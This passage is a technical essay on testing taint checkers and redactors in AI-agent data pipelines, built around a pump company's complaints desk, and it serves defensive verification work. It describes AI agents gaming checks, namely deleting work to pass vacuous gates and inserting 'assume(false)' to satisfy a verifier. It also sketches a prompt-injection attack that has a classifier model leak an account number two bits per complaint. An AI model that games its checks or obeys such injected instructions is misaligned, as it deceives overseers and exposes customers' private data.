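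The checker can also lose a label before the data reaches the redactor, for instance when `summarise` passes its result through a file that the checker doesn't track. The redactor then receives Maria Keller's name without a "secret" label.

A pipeline can also pass because the checker never reaches a particular sink or sanitizer. If developers wrap `send_email` in their own function and the checker can't analyze that function's code, it may find no sinks in the pipeline. The rule "no sink receives a secret" then holds vacuously, because the checker has no sinks to test.

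Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, found vacuous passes in their own security tests. Their system counts an AI agent's task as finished only when a separate program, the gate, accepts the result. Three of their tests checked the tools that the system offers to agents, for instance that no tool takes a file path. When they changed the code to register no tools, all three tests still passed.

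A pass may also be vacuous because of the check itself. One of their gates was meant to catch invented legal citations. It built a search pattern from the abbreviations in a reference file of known law reports, then verified every citation that matched. An invented case in a report missing from the file never matched, so the gate found no invalid citations and passed the document. A taint checker would have the same blind spot if it labeled a complaint "secret" only when the redactor's own name detector found something in it. If the detector found nothing in a complaint that contained a name, the complaint would get no label and the name no placeholder, so the pipeline would pass even though redaction had failed.

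A checker that relies on logical proof can pass a pipeline vacuously if its assumptions contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose one line of the company's policy restricts `summarise` to English complaints, and another restricts this desk to German ones. No run satisfies both, so the checker could prove that no run leaks.

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe a case from their translation of a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean, a proof-checking language. One theorem concerned the zeros of the Fresnel integral. The source lists the zeros in order of absolute value, but the Lean version assumed a list of all the zeros in one quadrant with steadily increasing real parts. No such list exists, because some zeros in that quadrant have real parts arbitrarily close to zero. The proof still compiled, and every language-model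 judge in their comparison accepted the translation.

The check that caught the vacuous proof replaces the theorem's conclusion with an opaque statement, about which nothing is known, and recompiles the proof. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion. A proof-based taint checker could similarly try to prove an absurd claim from the same policy, for example that the raw complaint contains no private data. A successful proof would reveal a contradiction in the policy.

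Mei and Douglas ran this check alongside simpler tests for trivial proofs. On 617 statements from research projects, the combined vacuity check raised 12 flags. Four were real defects and eight were false alarms. A routine proof can also trigger a flag, so a flag is only a reason to examine the assumptions.

An AI agent might also introduce a contradiction on purpose. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites a project in which a model learned to satisfy a program verifier by inserting `assume(false)`, an assumption from which every claim follows. An agent that can edit the policy used to check its own pipeline could pass the check in the same way.

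### When there was nothing to clean

Some passes that don't depend on the redactor are harmless. The pump company may run all outgoing text through `redact`, including pages from the published manual. Those pages contain no customer data, so the pass would be correct even without the redactor.

Bhardwaj and colleagues had to separate such cases by hand. They tested their gates on deliberately damaged work and at first counted 21 results that a gate had wrongly accepted, but on review seven of these were not errors. For example, one task required that no software test contain a fixed waiting time. The damage had emptied the tests' bodies, including any waiting times, so the gate correctly accepted the result.

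A taint policy is a prohibition, so an email without private data complies with it no matter why the data is absent. If the "secret" label is missing at the redactor's input, somebody who knows the source has to decide whether that input should contain private data. If it shouldn't, the record should say "no sensitive input" instead of "redacted", because the run didn't test the redactor. Bhardwaj and colleagues do the same in one of their results tables, where they wrote "not measured" instead of zero for a group that had no correct work on which a gate could have raised a false alarm.

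### An acceptance procedure

Before the company gives the redactor credit for a pass, it can make three checks:

1. **Label check.** Confirm that "secret" is in the label of the redactor's input.
2. **Removal test.** Replace the redactor's transfer rule with "output label equals input label" and confirm that the verdict changes to fail.
3. **Marker run.** Put an invented customer into a complaint, run the real pipeline, and confirm that her details reach the redactor but not the email.

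In the running example, the label check succeeds because `summary` is labeled secret and untrusted. "Untrusted" alone would not be enough, since the redactor claims to remove only "secret". The removal test changes one label:

| | Normal rule | Redactor's rule removed |
|---|---|---|
| `summary` | secret, untrusted | secret, untrusted |
| `clean` | untrusted | secret, untrusted |
| Verdict | pass | fail: "secret" in the email body |

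The test has to produce this failure and no other. If a typo in the edited configuration crashes the checker, a script that accepts any result except "pass" will record a success.

Hill made this mistake with a tool that tested a verifier by disabling its checks one at a time. The tool counted each change as detected if the test suite failed, and it reported a score of 119 out of 119. But two tests were already failing before the tool disabled anything, so the suite failed every time. In another case, a script reported that the verifier had rejected all 16 forged inputs, when the verifier had never started. A tester can avoid both errors by first confirming that the unmodified pipeline passes, and then counting a failure only if it identifies the right sink and the right kind of taint.

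For the marker run, the company might invent a customer called Odile Brankovec with account 9313-5508, and have her complain of a leaking valve. The details should look like real ones. Cai and colleagues plant random strings to trace data through agents, but a redactor would rightly leave a random string alone, because it resembles neither a name nor an account number. The tester then inspects the text that enters the redactor and the email that leaves the company:

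- If the name and number enter the redactor and neither appears in the email, the redactor has removed them in this run.
- If either appears in the email, the pipeline leaks.
- If neither enters the redactor, the run has tested nothing. The model may have left the customer's details out of its summary, and the tester should try again with a complaint that makes them relevant, such as a request for a call back.
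- If no email leaves the company, the run has tested nothing either.

Missing runs are easy to overlook. In one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments, a missing setting made the agent's program exit at once, but the log showed several failed attempts at the task when the agent had made none. In a leak test, the same fault would look like a pass, because a program that never runs leaks nothing.

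The tester also needs a control run with the redactor switched off and the email sent to a test mailbox, where the search should find Odile Brankovec's name. If it doesn't, perhaps because the mail program encodes the text before sending it, the search could not have found a leak in the normal run either.

The redactor's own report, such as "2 items removed", can't replace this inspection. Bhardwaj and colleagues define a *self-attested* check as one in which the thing being checked supplies the answer. One of their tests, for a software installer, used a stand-in for the computer's Python system that always reported success, although many real systems refuse that kind of installation. The test therefore passed for as long as the fault existed. Running a marker through a simplified stand-in for the redactor would be equally uninformative.

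It also helps to plant a detail that should survive redaction, such as the leaking valve. A redactor that returns empty text for every complaint removes every marker, so the tester should confirm that the email still mentions the valve.

Together, the three checks distinguish most of the situations described so far:

| Situation | "Secret" enters the redactor | Verdict after removal | Marker in a real run |
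|---|---|---|---|
| The redactor does its work | yes | fail | reaches the redactor only |
| The source has no label, or the checker lost it | no | pass | reaches the redactor |
| The checker doesn't recognize the email tool as a sink | yes | pass | reaches the redactor |
| The branch with the redactor and the email never runs | yes | fail | doesn't reach the redactor |
| The pipeline handles no private data | no | pass | doesn't reach the redactor |
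| `redact` returns its input unchanged | yes | fail | reaches the email |

Only the marker run detects the dead branch and the useless redactor, but it can't replace the other two checks. When the source has no label, a marker run may look perfect because the redactor happens to work, even though the checker would also pass the pipeline without a redactor.

### Two redactors in series

The removal test can mislead if the pipeline has more than one redactor. Suppose the company adds another at its mail gateway:

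```
draft = redact(summary)
clean = gateway_redact(draft)
send_email(to=SUPPLIER, body=clean)
```

Both rules subtract "secret", so either is enough for a pass.

| Rules in force | Label of the body | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both | untrusted | pass |
| Only `redact` | untrusted | pass |
| Only `gateway_redact` | untrusted | pass |
| Neither | secret, untrusted | fail |

If the company removes one rule at a time, the verdict never changes, and the company might wrongly conclude that neither redactor matters. It has to remove both rules together to test whether they do.

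Chockler and colleagues treat this as a problem about causes. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and also without Billy's, yet it would be odd to say that neither throw had anything to do with it. They therefore ask how many other things must change before the outcome depends on a given component. If the smallest such number is *k*, the component's *degree of responsibility* is

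1 / (*k* + 1).

A single redactor has degree 1 because the verdict already depends on it. With two in series, the company must remove one before the verdict depends on the other, so each has degree 1/2. With three, each has degree 1/3. A component that can't affect the outcome under any such change has degree 0, and the removal test is meant to detect such components.

A low degree isn't a defect. Chockler and colleagues note that engineers often duplicate components on purpose, and that a component with degree 1 is a single point of failure. A second redactor may catch a name that the first missed, but the labels don't indicate whether it does. Two redactors that use the same name detector will miss the same names, and the checker would give them the same labels as two that work differently. If the company counts on the gateway as a backup, it should repeat the marker run with `redact` switched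 off.

The company doesn't need to test every combination of redactors, because under the rules described earlier, removing a sanitizer can only add taint. It can start by removing every rule that clears "secret". If the pipeline still passes, it would also pass with only some of those rules removed, so the pass doesn't depend on any redactor. If the pipeline fails, the company can restore the rules one at a time. When the redactors are in series, restoring any one of them brings back the pass. When they are on separate branches, each with its own email, restoring one still leaves the other branch failing, because the pass depends on each redactor individually (each has degree 1).

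A test of the checker can likewise pass only because a backup check caught the problem. Hill wrote tests with forged inputs, each meant to trigger one check in his verifier. Several passed only because a different check, which compares file fingerprints, caught the forgery first. He rewrote those tests. For most of the checks he tested, disabling the check then made the verifier accept the forgery.

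### The removal test and the truth of the assumption

The removal test shows that the verdict depends on the assumption that `redact` removes private data. It doesn't show that the assumption is true, because the checker never runs the redactor's code.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), a study of another kind of checker, gives an idea of how different these two questions can be. It examined programs that a language model had written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer can add an `ensures` clause, which states what the result of a piece of code must satisfy, and the verifier then tries to prove it. Without such a clause, the verifier still proves more basic facts, such as that the program terminates.

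Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an existing method for generating verified programs and applied it to 164 programming problems, with ten attempts at each. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the attempts. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no `ensures` clause, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately written specification. For most of them, passing verification did not show that the program solved the problem. Vempaty and colleagues warn that the lack of a reference to a specification doesn't prove that a verdict is vacuous, since a programmer can write a meaningful requirement directly into the `ensures` clause. They also trace the result to the method's instructions, whose example program has no `ensures` clause.

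Their own system rejects any program part whose `ensures` clauses don't refer to the specification, but some of the programs it accepted were still wrong. On two sets of problems, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed tests that the system had not seen. One possible cause is a weak specification. In their example, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires the result to be at least zero, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. Errors in translating the programs or in the tests themselves could explain other failures.

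The difference between the two checks applies to redactors, though these percentages don't. Requiring a reference to the specification is like the removal test, since both check whether a verdict involves the right assumption. The hidden tests are like the marker run, since both check whether the assumption holds in particular cases. But one invented customer is a very small sample, and passing the marker run doesn't show that the redactor does what it must with every other name.

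### How often checks pass on nothing

Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured how common vacuous checks were in their own software, as did Hill. Their methods would work on a taint checker, but neither studied one, so their figures are not estimates for taint analysis.

Bhardwaj and colleagues define a gate as vacuous if its condition holds when the agent's work is missing or empty. They prove that an agent can then finish the task in one attempt by deleting its work. The agent is allowed to change its own files, so the deletion breaks no rule. The gate's condition holds for the missing work, so the system records the task as done.

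In one task, an agent had to repair a set of accounts. The gate required total debits to equal total credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty set of accounts passes, because both totals are zero and no transaction lacks a category. The agent's instructions forbade deleting transactions, but the gate didn't enforce this. The fix was to list the original transactions and require all of them to be present.

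To find such gates, they automatically damaged work that a gate had accepted, for example by emptying the file, and had language models write subtler damage without seeing the gate's code. They found 47 defects in a catalogue of 69 tasks that had already passed review. They describe all 47 as vacuity, but in their own breakdown a gate accepted defective work in only 34 cases, some of them after an incomplete repair. In two cases it rejected good work, and in eleven it reported that it couldn't run when it should have rejected the work.

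After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 171 automatically damaged results. Bhardwaj and colleagues then tried a new type of damage that kept the structure of the work but removed its content, and the same gates accepted 14 of 60 (23%). One gate accepted a data-processing agreement that consisted only of headings. The old tests could find no more defects, but the gates still had some. A company that has repaired its redactor until it removes Odile Brankovec's name is in the same position, and should next test it on something different, such as an account number split across two lines.

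They also searched their own system's 2,811 tests for assertions that would pass on an empty collection, and found them in 14 tests. An author had written one of these tests on a day spent repairing the same fault elsewhere. Their search tool at first missed one of the two common forms of the fault.

The measuring program had a gap too, because it could read only one type of gate and skipped the others without an error message. The reported results therefore covered 34 tasks instead of 57. A taint checker can guard against this by printing how many sources, sinks and redactors it has recognized, and by stopping without a verdict if those counts differ from what the company expects.

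Hill studied a verifier for evidence bundles, which are files meant to let a stranger confirm published results about AI agents. An outside auditor had submitted a bundle that claimed 9,999 results when the evidence contained three. The auditor had replaced one evidence file with the word `null` and updated its fingerprint to match. The verifier then had no data from which to recompute the results, so it found no disagreement and accepted the bundle.

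After repairing this, Hill counted 112 places where the verifier could record a reason for refusing a bundle. He deleted them one at a time and ran all the tests after each deletion. For 75 of the 112, no test failed. Hill had made 16 forged bundles to prove that the verifier could refuse, but when he used them alone, they revealed only 10 of the deletions. They could not have revealed more than 16, because each bundle can reveal the loss of at most one refusal.

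He then compared two ways of improving the tests. After he repaired four more forgeries and added a test for each, the tests still covered only 37 of the original 112 refusals, and the repairs had added seven new refusals, five of them untested. When he instead wrote a test for each refusal whose deletion had gone unnoticed, coverage rose to 112 of 119. As he acknowledges, much of that gain follows from the design, because he wrote each test to detect one of the deletions that the score counts. He also wrote the verifier and made all the measurements.

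A company could test its taint policy the same way, by deleting one line at a time and checking whether a set of deliberately leaky pipelines still fails. A pipeline that leaks from one source to one sink will wrongly pass if the policy line for either is deleted. If the policy lists five sources and three sinks, five such pipelines can cover all eight lines, provided each source and each sink appears at least once. Each pipeline should contain only one leak, because a second would keep the verdict at "fail" and hide the deletion.

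This method can't detect a check that was never written. Hill's tests eventually detected the deletion of each of the 143 refusals he counted as reachable, but the auditor showed that the verifier would still accept a bundle in which one piece of evidence was only a link to a file outside the bundle. No refusal covered that case, so there was none to delete. A taint policy that omits `read_attachment` would likewise get a perfect score.

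The result also goes out of date. Hill's score had reached 100% once before, but fell to 97% when he added a new type of bundle with twelve refusals, some of them untested. An agent pipeline changes in the same way whenever developers give it another tool, so the company has to repeat the deletions as well as the three acceptance checks.

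## What must be true of a redaction step before it may clear taint

When a checker removes "secret" from the label of a redacted text, it assumes that the text no longer depends on the secret. This is noninterference applied to a single step, and it gives a two-run requirement for the redactor: for any two texts *x* and *x*′ that differ only in the secret,

redact(*x*) = redact(*x*′).

A redaction step may clear taint only if any two texts that differ only in their sensitive data produce the same output. Nobody who reads the output can then tell which text went in, no matter how much computing power or background knowledge they have. One pair with different outputs disproves this property, but a proof has to cover every pair. A redactor with faulty detection also fails the requirement. If it recognizes "Maria Keller" but misses "Ahmed Said", it produces different outputs for the two customers.

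For a redactor built on a language model, the comparison again has to use probabilities. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) state such a requirement for whole agents, under which changing the secret may change the probability of any observable outcome by at most a tolerance δ. They use it as a standard for comparison and don't claim that their own system meets it. They also note that a finite number of test runs can't establish it for an agent whose behavior is unrestricted.

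### Four redactors applied to the complaint

Let the secret be the customer's name, and compare the sentences "Maria Keller's pump leaks at the valve" and "Ahmed Said's pump leaks at the valve". Four common kinds of redactor replace the names as follows (the pseudonym numbers and hashes are invented):

| Redactor | Maria Keller | Ahmed Said | Same output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed placeholder | `[NAME]` | `[NAME]` | yes |
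| Mask of the same length | `************` | `**********` | no |
| Consistent pseudonym | `PERSON_17` | `PERSON_42` | no |
| Hash | `9c1f04` | `e07b52` | no |

The fixed placeholder meets the requirement if the redactor finds every name. A reader can still count the placeholders and learn how many times the complaint names somebody. This is a leak only if the company counts that number as secret, so the company has to decide what is secret before it can test any redactor.

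The mask fails because Maria Keller's name has twelve characters, including the space, and Ahmed Said's has ten.

The pseudonym fails because the redactor always gives the same customer the same number. The supplier can't read the name from the number, but it can link all of Maria Keller's complaints, and if it identifies her in one, it has identified her in all. Restarting the numbering in each message would prevent this, and both sentences would then contain `PERSON_1`. But the supplier could still tell whether two names in the same message belong to the same person. The company may want the supplier to see such links, for instance to recognize a customer whose pump fails repeatedly. In that case, the company should record in its policy that it has decided to release this information.

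The hash reveals the most of the four, although it looks the most opaque, because someone with a list of customers can hash each entry and look for a match, just as they could with account numbers. Outsiders can't do this if the company mixes a secret key into the hash, but the result is still a consistent pseudonym.

### Measuring a partial leak in bits

A redactor that fails the two-run test may leak a little or a lot. The field of *quantitative information flow* measures how much by comparing an observer's uncertainty about the secret before and after seeing the output, usually in bits. Learning one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities.

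Suppose the pump company has 1,000 customers, each equally likely to have written the complaint, and 60 of them have names of twelve characters. A supplier who sees twelve asterisks can rule out the other 940 and has learned

log₂(1000/60) ≈ 4.1 bits.

The full name would reveal log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. The supplier's chance of guessing the name in one try has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 60.

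These 4.1 bits apply to one particular output. A rare length gives away more, and a common one less. *Quantifying Information Leakage in Finite Order Deterministic Programs* (2010) computes an average from the number of secrets that share each output. If *N* secrets are equally likely and the redactor sorts them into groups of sizes *n*₁, *n*₂, …, with one output per group, the average leakage is

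Σ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) · log₂(*N*/*n*ᵢ).

Suppose the 1,000 names have six different lengths, shared by 300, 300, 200, 139, 60 and 1 customers. A mask that preserves length then leaks an average of about 2.2 bits per customer. But it leaks all 10 bits about the customer whose name is the only one of its length, because the length identifies that customer.

The average number of bits leaked can be a poor guide to how likely an attacker is to learn a secret. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) compares two programs that handle a 64-bit secret. The first always reveals the last 9 bits, which leaves an attacker only a 2⁻⁵⁵ chance of guessing the rest. The second reveals the whole secret one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise. It leaks just over 8 bits on average, so it counts as safer by this measure, even though an attacker gets the whole secret far more often.

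Redactors can differ in the same way. Compare the length mask with a fixed placeholder whose detector overlooks 125 of the 1,000 names and prints them in full:

| | Length mask | Placeholder, 125 names overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| Average leakage | 2.2 bits | 1.4 bits |
| Chance of naming the customer in one guess | 0.6% | 12.6% |
| Customers identified with certainty | 1 | 125 |

The placeholder leaks fewer bits on average than the mask but is about twenty times as likely to reveal who the customer is. For this reason, some researchers measure leakage by the chance of a correct first guess. Their measure, *min-entropy leakage*, is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which that chance rises. It is 2.6 bits for the mask and 7.0 bits for the placeholder.

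Some redactors can be compared without choosing a measure of leakage. A mask that keeps the space, `***** ******`, reveals the lengths of the first and last names separately. Any two names that look the same under this mask also look the same under the plain one. According to *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011), a redactor related to another in this way leaks at least as much for every distribution of secrets, whether leakage is measured by average bits, the chance of success within a given number of guesses, or the expected number of guesses. The company can therefore rank the two masks without knowing how common each name is.

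### What a bound in bits promises

If a redactor can produce at most *k* different outputs, then on average, seeing the output raises an observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try by at most a factor of *k*. For each output, the observer makes one guess, and the probability that this output occurs and the guess is right can't exceed the prior probability of the most likely secret. Adding these up over all the outputs gives at most *k* times that prior probability. The bound holds for every distribution of secrets, and in bits, it is log₂ *k*.

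The bound limits how much information can leak, but not what that information is about. A single bit could reveal whether an account number is even, or whether the customer is suing the company. An adversary may gain from guessing a part or a property of the secret, as well as from guessing the whole secret in one try (Alvim, 2018).

Even a small leak can identify someone when combined with side information. If the supplier knows that only 20 customers own the pump, and that only one of them has a twelve-character name, the mask's length identifies her. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone discuss attackers who collect personal details from social networks and online forums, and propose a measure that accounts for an attacker's prior beliefs, including mistaken ones. The *k*-fold bound still holds, but a bound of 16 gives little protection if the supplier has already narrowed the candidates to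 a few people.

A bound covers only one use of the redactor. If several emails about the same customer each reveal a different detail, together they can identify her. A company that relies on a bound has to add up the bits revealed by all releases about the same secret.

### Two conditions for cutting a flow by redaction

Li and colleagues describe PACE, a monitor that applies an independence requirement to agents' tool calls. It inspects each call just before it runs and records in a graph where the call's arguments came from. If a path in the graph leads from protected or untrusted data to an effect that the deployment has marked as unsafe, PACE must cut that path.

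The monitor can cut these paths either by blocking the call or by editing every argument that lies on one. For example, if both the recipient and the body of an email derive from the complaint, redacting only the body leaves the path through the recipient open. Li and colleagues prove that, under their rules for building the graph, the minimum cut is always one of these two options.

Redaction counts as cutting an argument's path only if two declarations are in place:

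- **Content condition:** the redacted value is independent of the original in content, length and structure.
- **Occurrence condition:** whether the call happens doesn't depend on the redacted argument.

The content condition is the two-run requirement. Li and colleagues give the length-preserving mask as an example that fails it. A redactor that blanks every cell of a table but keeps the number of rows also fails, because the row count is part of the "structure".

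The occurrence condition covers leaks like the one in the VIP example, where the arrival of an email reveals something however well its text is redacted. With an agent, the model may determine whether an email is sent. For example, it might email the supplier only when a complaint mentions an injury. The redactor runs after that decision, so redaction can't hide it.

Establishing the occurrence condition requires knowing whether the model would have made the same call with a different argument, but the monitor observes only the current run. PACE therefore assumes by default that whether a call occurs may depend on its arguments, and an operator has to declare any exception for a specific tool and argument. Operators rarely have a basis for declaring one when a model chose the call. Without a declaration, redaction doesn't count as cutting the path, and blocking is usually the only option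 left. Li and colleagues say this is why PACE blocks at most sites instead of editing.

The pump company is better off because its own program calls `send_email` once for every complaint, whatever it contains. The company can truthfully declare the occurrence condition for the body, as long as no earlier step stops the run because of something in the complaint.

Even when the call is fixed, the model can still influence what the email contains. Li and colleagues give the example of an add-on whose code always calls `send_email(body)`, with written instructions that tell the model how to compose the body. One version of the instructions uses a fixed template, and another has the model copy a password into the text. Because the code is the same in both, a proof about the code alone can't distinguish the safe version from the leaking one. Li and colleagues prove that evidence about the code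 is sufficient if the inputs the model chooses are independent of the secret.

In the company's pipeline, the model might summarize one complaint as "The valve leaks" and another, identical except for the name, as "There is a leak at the valve". Neither summary contains a name, so a perfect redactor returns both unchanged, and the supplier receives different emails. The redactor still meets its own requirement, because the summaries differ in more than the name. So the company has to apply the two-run requirement to `summarise` and `redact` together, from the complaint to the email. Testing only the redactor would miss any information about the name carried by the model's choice of words.

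### What PACE verifies, and what its tests measured

Before a cut takes effect in the certified version of PACE, a separate verifier rebuilds the graph from the log and checks ten conditions, including that the cut separates the sources from the unsafe effect and that each edit matches the deployment's registry. For the content and occurrence conditions, it checks only that the operator has declared that they hold. Li and colleagues write that no automatic check can verify that these declarations are true. If an operator wrongly declares that a length mask is independent of the name, the verifier accepts the cut. Rebuilding the graph doesn't reveal the mistake, because the verifier uses the same registry as the component that proposed the cut.

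Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight security benchmarks with three families of models. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defenses and tied for the lowest in 14. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by at most three percentage points compared with an undefended agent.

The tested version is weaker than the one the theorems cover. The certified version keeps every cut in place and rechecks the final form of the call. The tested version can send a call that the path check blocked if a separate check finds that the user's request authorizes it, which leaves the path uncut. It can also apply prepared repairs without rechecking the repaired call.

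An experiment with one model on a smaller set of cases gives an idea of what strict cutting costs. The figures are utility scores on two of the benchmarks, in percent:

| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| Path check alone | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Complete tested version | 67.2 | 33.3 |

The path check alone reduced attack success to zero on both benchmarks, but it left the agent nearly useless. Most of the usefulness the agent regained came from restoring blocked calls, not from redaction. In the AgentDyn runs, the monitor recorded 5,842 proposed cuts in 6,647 guarded calls, but it never carried out an edit that let a call proceed. So the benchmark results support PACE's authorization checks more than they support redaction as a way of clearing taint.

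### Why full independence is often too strict

Requiring independence blocks nearly every call. *APPA* (2026) argues that tool-using agents become unable to proceed when taint can only grow, and examines which changes could make a blocked action permissible.

This difficulty predates agents. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that noninterference rejects even a program that checks passwords, because a failed login reveals that the attempted password was wrong. Agent designs have the same difficulty. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, the language model that approves releases is supposed to return "safe" only if the proposed text is semantically unrelated to every protected record. If the complaint is the protected record, the word "leak" alone should fail this test.

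If the company tries to avoid the conflict by treating only the name and the account number as secret, the email may still identify the customer. Under the two-run requirement, two complaints that differ only in those details must then lead to the same email, and everything else may pass. If a customer writes "I run the only bakery in the village", that sentence may pass because it is the same in both complaints.

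It is safer to list what the supplier may learn and treat everything else as secret. Sabelfeld and Sands express such permissions by grouping secrets that an observer may not tell apart. Their example is a program that may reveal whether a secret number is even or odd. They assume that the observer already knows this, and require that the output reveal nothing more:

*m* mod 2 = *n* mod 2 implies *s*(*m*) = *s*(*n*),

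where *s* gives the program's public output for each secret. If every secret belongs to one large group, this becomes ordinary noninterference. If every secret has a group of its own, the program may reveal everything. A useful policy lies in between.

### Four dimensions of declassification

Grouping secrets specifies *what* a program may release and leaves open the other three dimensions of declassification: *who*, *where* and *when*. The pump company could write a rule for each of the four, and each rule on its own would leave a gap:

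| Dimension | Possible rule | Leak that the rule alone permits |
|---|---|---|
| What | The supplier may learn only the complaint category. | An attacker influences how the model assigns categories. |
| Who | No outsider may influence a release. | The company's own program sends the whole complaint. |
| Where | Data may leave only through `redact`. | `redact` overlooks a name. |
| When | Data may leave only after the customer has agreed to a repair. | After she agrees, anything may leave. |

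A taint checker's transfer rule for `redact` is a "where" rule, which confines the release to one place in the program but doesn't limit what is released there. Askarov and Sabelfeld argue in *Localized Delimited Release* that defenses along different dimensions have to work together to prevent *laundering*, the use of a permitted release to extract other secrets. Their own definition restricts both what is released and where.

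*A Model for Delimited Information Release*, by Sabelfeld and Myers, defines a "what" policy called **delimited release**. A programmer marks expressions whose values the program may reveal, called *escape hatches*. If two starting states differ only in their secrets and every escape hatch has the same value in both, the program must produce the same public results from both.

The starting state matters. Suppose a web form has a field for the complaint category, and the policy allows the program to release that field:

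```
form.category = form.account_number
send_email(to=SUPPLIER, body=declassify(form.category))
```

A checker that clears "secret" at every `declassify` would pass this program, and the supplier would receive the account number. Delimited release rejects the program because two forms with the same category but different account numbers lead to different emails.

However, the definition covers only which secrets an observer can tell apart, not how hard they are to recover. Sabelfeld and Sands show that if a policy permits the release of *f*(*h*), where *f* never gives two secrets the same value, it also permits the release of *h* itself. A company that makes the hash of an account number an escape hatch therefore also permits the release of the account number, as long as no two numbers share a hash. Delimited release also doesn't require the information to leave through the marked expression,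 so it isn't a "where" policy.

**Robust declassification** is a "who" policy. It compares a passive attacker, who only observes public results, with an active one, who can also change data or code in the system. A program is robust if the active attacker can learn no more about the secrets than the passive one can. The policy doesn't limit what the passive attacker learns, so a program that sends every complaint to the supplier in full is robust as long as no attacker can affect what it sends. If the model of the system includes no active attacker, every program is robust.

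The looser policy that Kim and colleagues consider for agents is a form of robust declassification, so a complaints desk can't rely on it, because outsiders write part of every input. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a weaker version, *qualified robustness*, for programs that endorse some untrusted data. It lets an attacker influence the release only through the endorsed values, and the analysis accounts for every value the endorsed data could take.

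Two recent designs for agents combine several dimensions. In *Agent libOS*, a person can approve the release of one exact message to one recipient. The system ties this single-use approval to a digest of the message, the recipient's identity, the versions of the source data and a deadline. The model can't grant the approval, and the source data keep their labels afterward. The person still has to judge what the message reveals. *MNC* (2026) describes a protocol for messages between agents. For example, a scheduling agent may need one feasible time but not the reason somebody is unavailable at other times. After delivery, the protocol also restricts recipients, forwarding, storage time, logging and use in memory.

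### The requirement for the pump company

The company can now replace "removes private data" with a requirement that is precise enough to test: the email reveals the complaint category and nothing else. For any two complaints *x* and *y*,

category(*x*) = category(*y*) implies email(*x*) = email(*y*).

Here "email" means everything the supplier can observe, including the recipient and the number of messages. The supplier can also see that a complaint arrived, so the company has to accept that or send emails on a fixed schedule.

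With four categories, the program might be:

```
complaint = read_complaint()
category  = classify(complaint)
if category not in CATEGORIES:
    category = "other"
send_email(to=SUPPLIER, body=REPORTS[category])
```

`CATEGORIES` contains "leak", "electrical fault", "broken part" and "other", and `REPORTS` contains one prewritten text for each. The model no longer writes a summary in its own words, so the supplier can receive only four different emails, and each complaint reveals at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. This follows the pattern that Santos-Grueiro recommends for releases in general, in which a model may propose a value, but trusted code puts it into a standard form, checks it against the policy and issues it for one particular field. The pattern allows values from a short fixed list but not free-text explanations.

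The word "category" still needs a definition that doesn't depend on the model. If it means "whatever `classify` returns", the requirement holds for every classifier, including one that returns "leak" when the account number is even and "other" when it is odd. The requirement would then limit how much the supplier learns but not what it learns about. If the customer selects the category from a menu on the complaint form, this problem doesn't arise, because the program can read that field and ignore the rest of the complaint. If a model has to assign the category, the company needs a separate standard, such as written criteria and a set of complaints that staff have classified by hand.

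An attacker could exploit a loose definition. Suppose the model that assigns categories can also read other customers' records, and the attacker can submit complaints and read the supplier's mail. A complaint might instruct the model to choose its category according to the first two bits of Maria Keller's account number. An eight-digit number contains about 26.6 bits, so fourteen complaints, each requesting the next two bits, would extract it. Each email would contain an approved category, but the program wouldn't be robust, because the attacker decides what the categories reveal. The company can prevent this by classifying each complaint in a fresh model call that sees only that complaint, so that the attacker's complaints could reveal only what the attacker had written.

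The supplier may also need to know when the pump arrived, to check whether it is still under warranty. The company can add the month of delivery to the list of permitted facts, and the requirement then applies to pairs of complaints with the same category and month. This allows 4 × 12 = 48 different emails, or at most 5.6 bits. If the supplier's own records show that only one pump went out in May, the email identifies Maria Keller even though it contains only permitted facts.

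## Methods for proving a sanitizer's code correct

A taint checker never examines the code inside `redact`, so evidence for the step's transfer rule must come from elsewhere. If the redactor is ordinary code, such as a function that finds and replaces account numbers, that evidence can be a proof, because ordinary code follows exact rules and a tool can reason about every text the code might receive.

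### Computing every possible output

Suppose the company's redactor deletes account numbers with one line:

```
clean = re.sub("[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{4}", "", summary)
```

The pattern matches four digits, a hyphen and four more digits, and the line deletes each match. The company wants to know whether an account number can still appear in the output. Testing can't settle this, because there is no limit to the number of possible summaries.

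*String analysis* can settle it. The technique represents a set of texts as a *finite automaton*, a machine that reads a text one character at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the text according to the state in which it ends. Even a small automaton can accept infinitely many texts. The analysis has four steps:

1. Start with an automaton that accepts every text, since the summary could contain anything.
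2. For each operation in the code, compute an automaton that accepts every text the operation could produce.
3. Build an automaton that accepts every dangerous text, which here means any text containing an account number.
4. Look for texts that both the output automaton and the danger automaton accept. If there are none, no account number can ever come out.

For the company's redactor there are such texts, and one of them is 4471-0093 itself. Working backward through the deletion gives an input that produces it:

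| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Summary | 444471-009371-0093 |
| After deleting the 4471-0093 in the middle | 4471-0093 |

The deletion joins the digits on either side into a new account number, and `re.sub` doesn't rescan text it has already passed. No customer would type this by accident. But if the model that writes the summary can also read customer records, an attacker could submit a complaint telling it to write account numbers this way.

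Replacing each match with `[ACCOUNT]` fixes the redactor. The placeholder keeps the two groups of digits apart, so the output and danger automata no longer accept any of the same texts. This proves that no account number in this format can get through.
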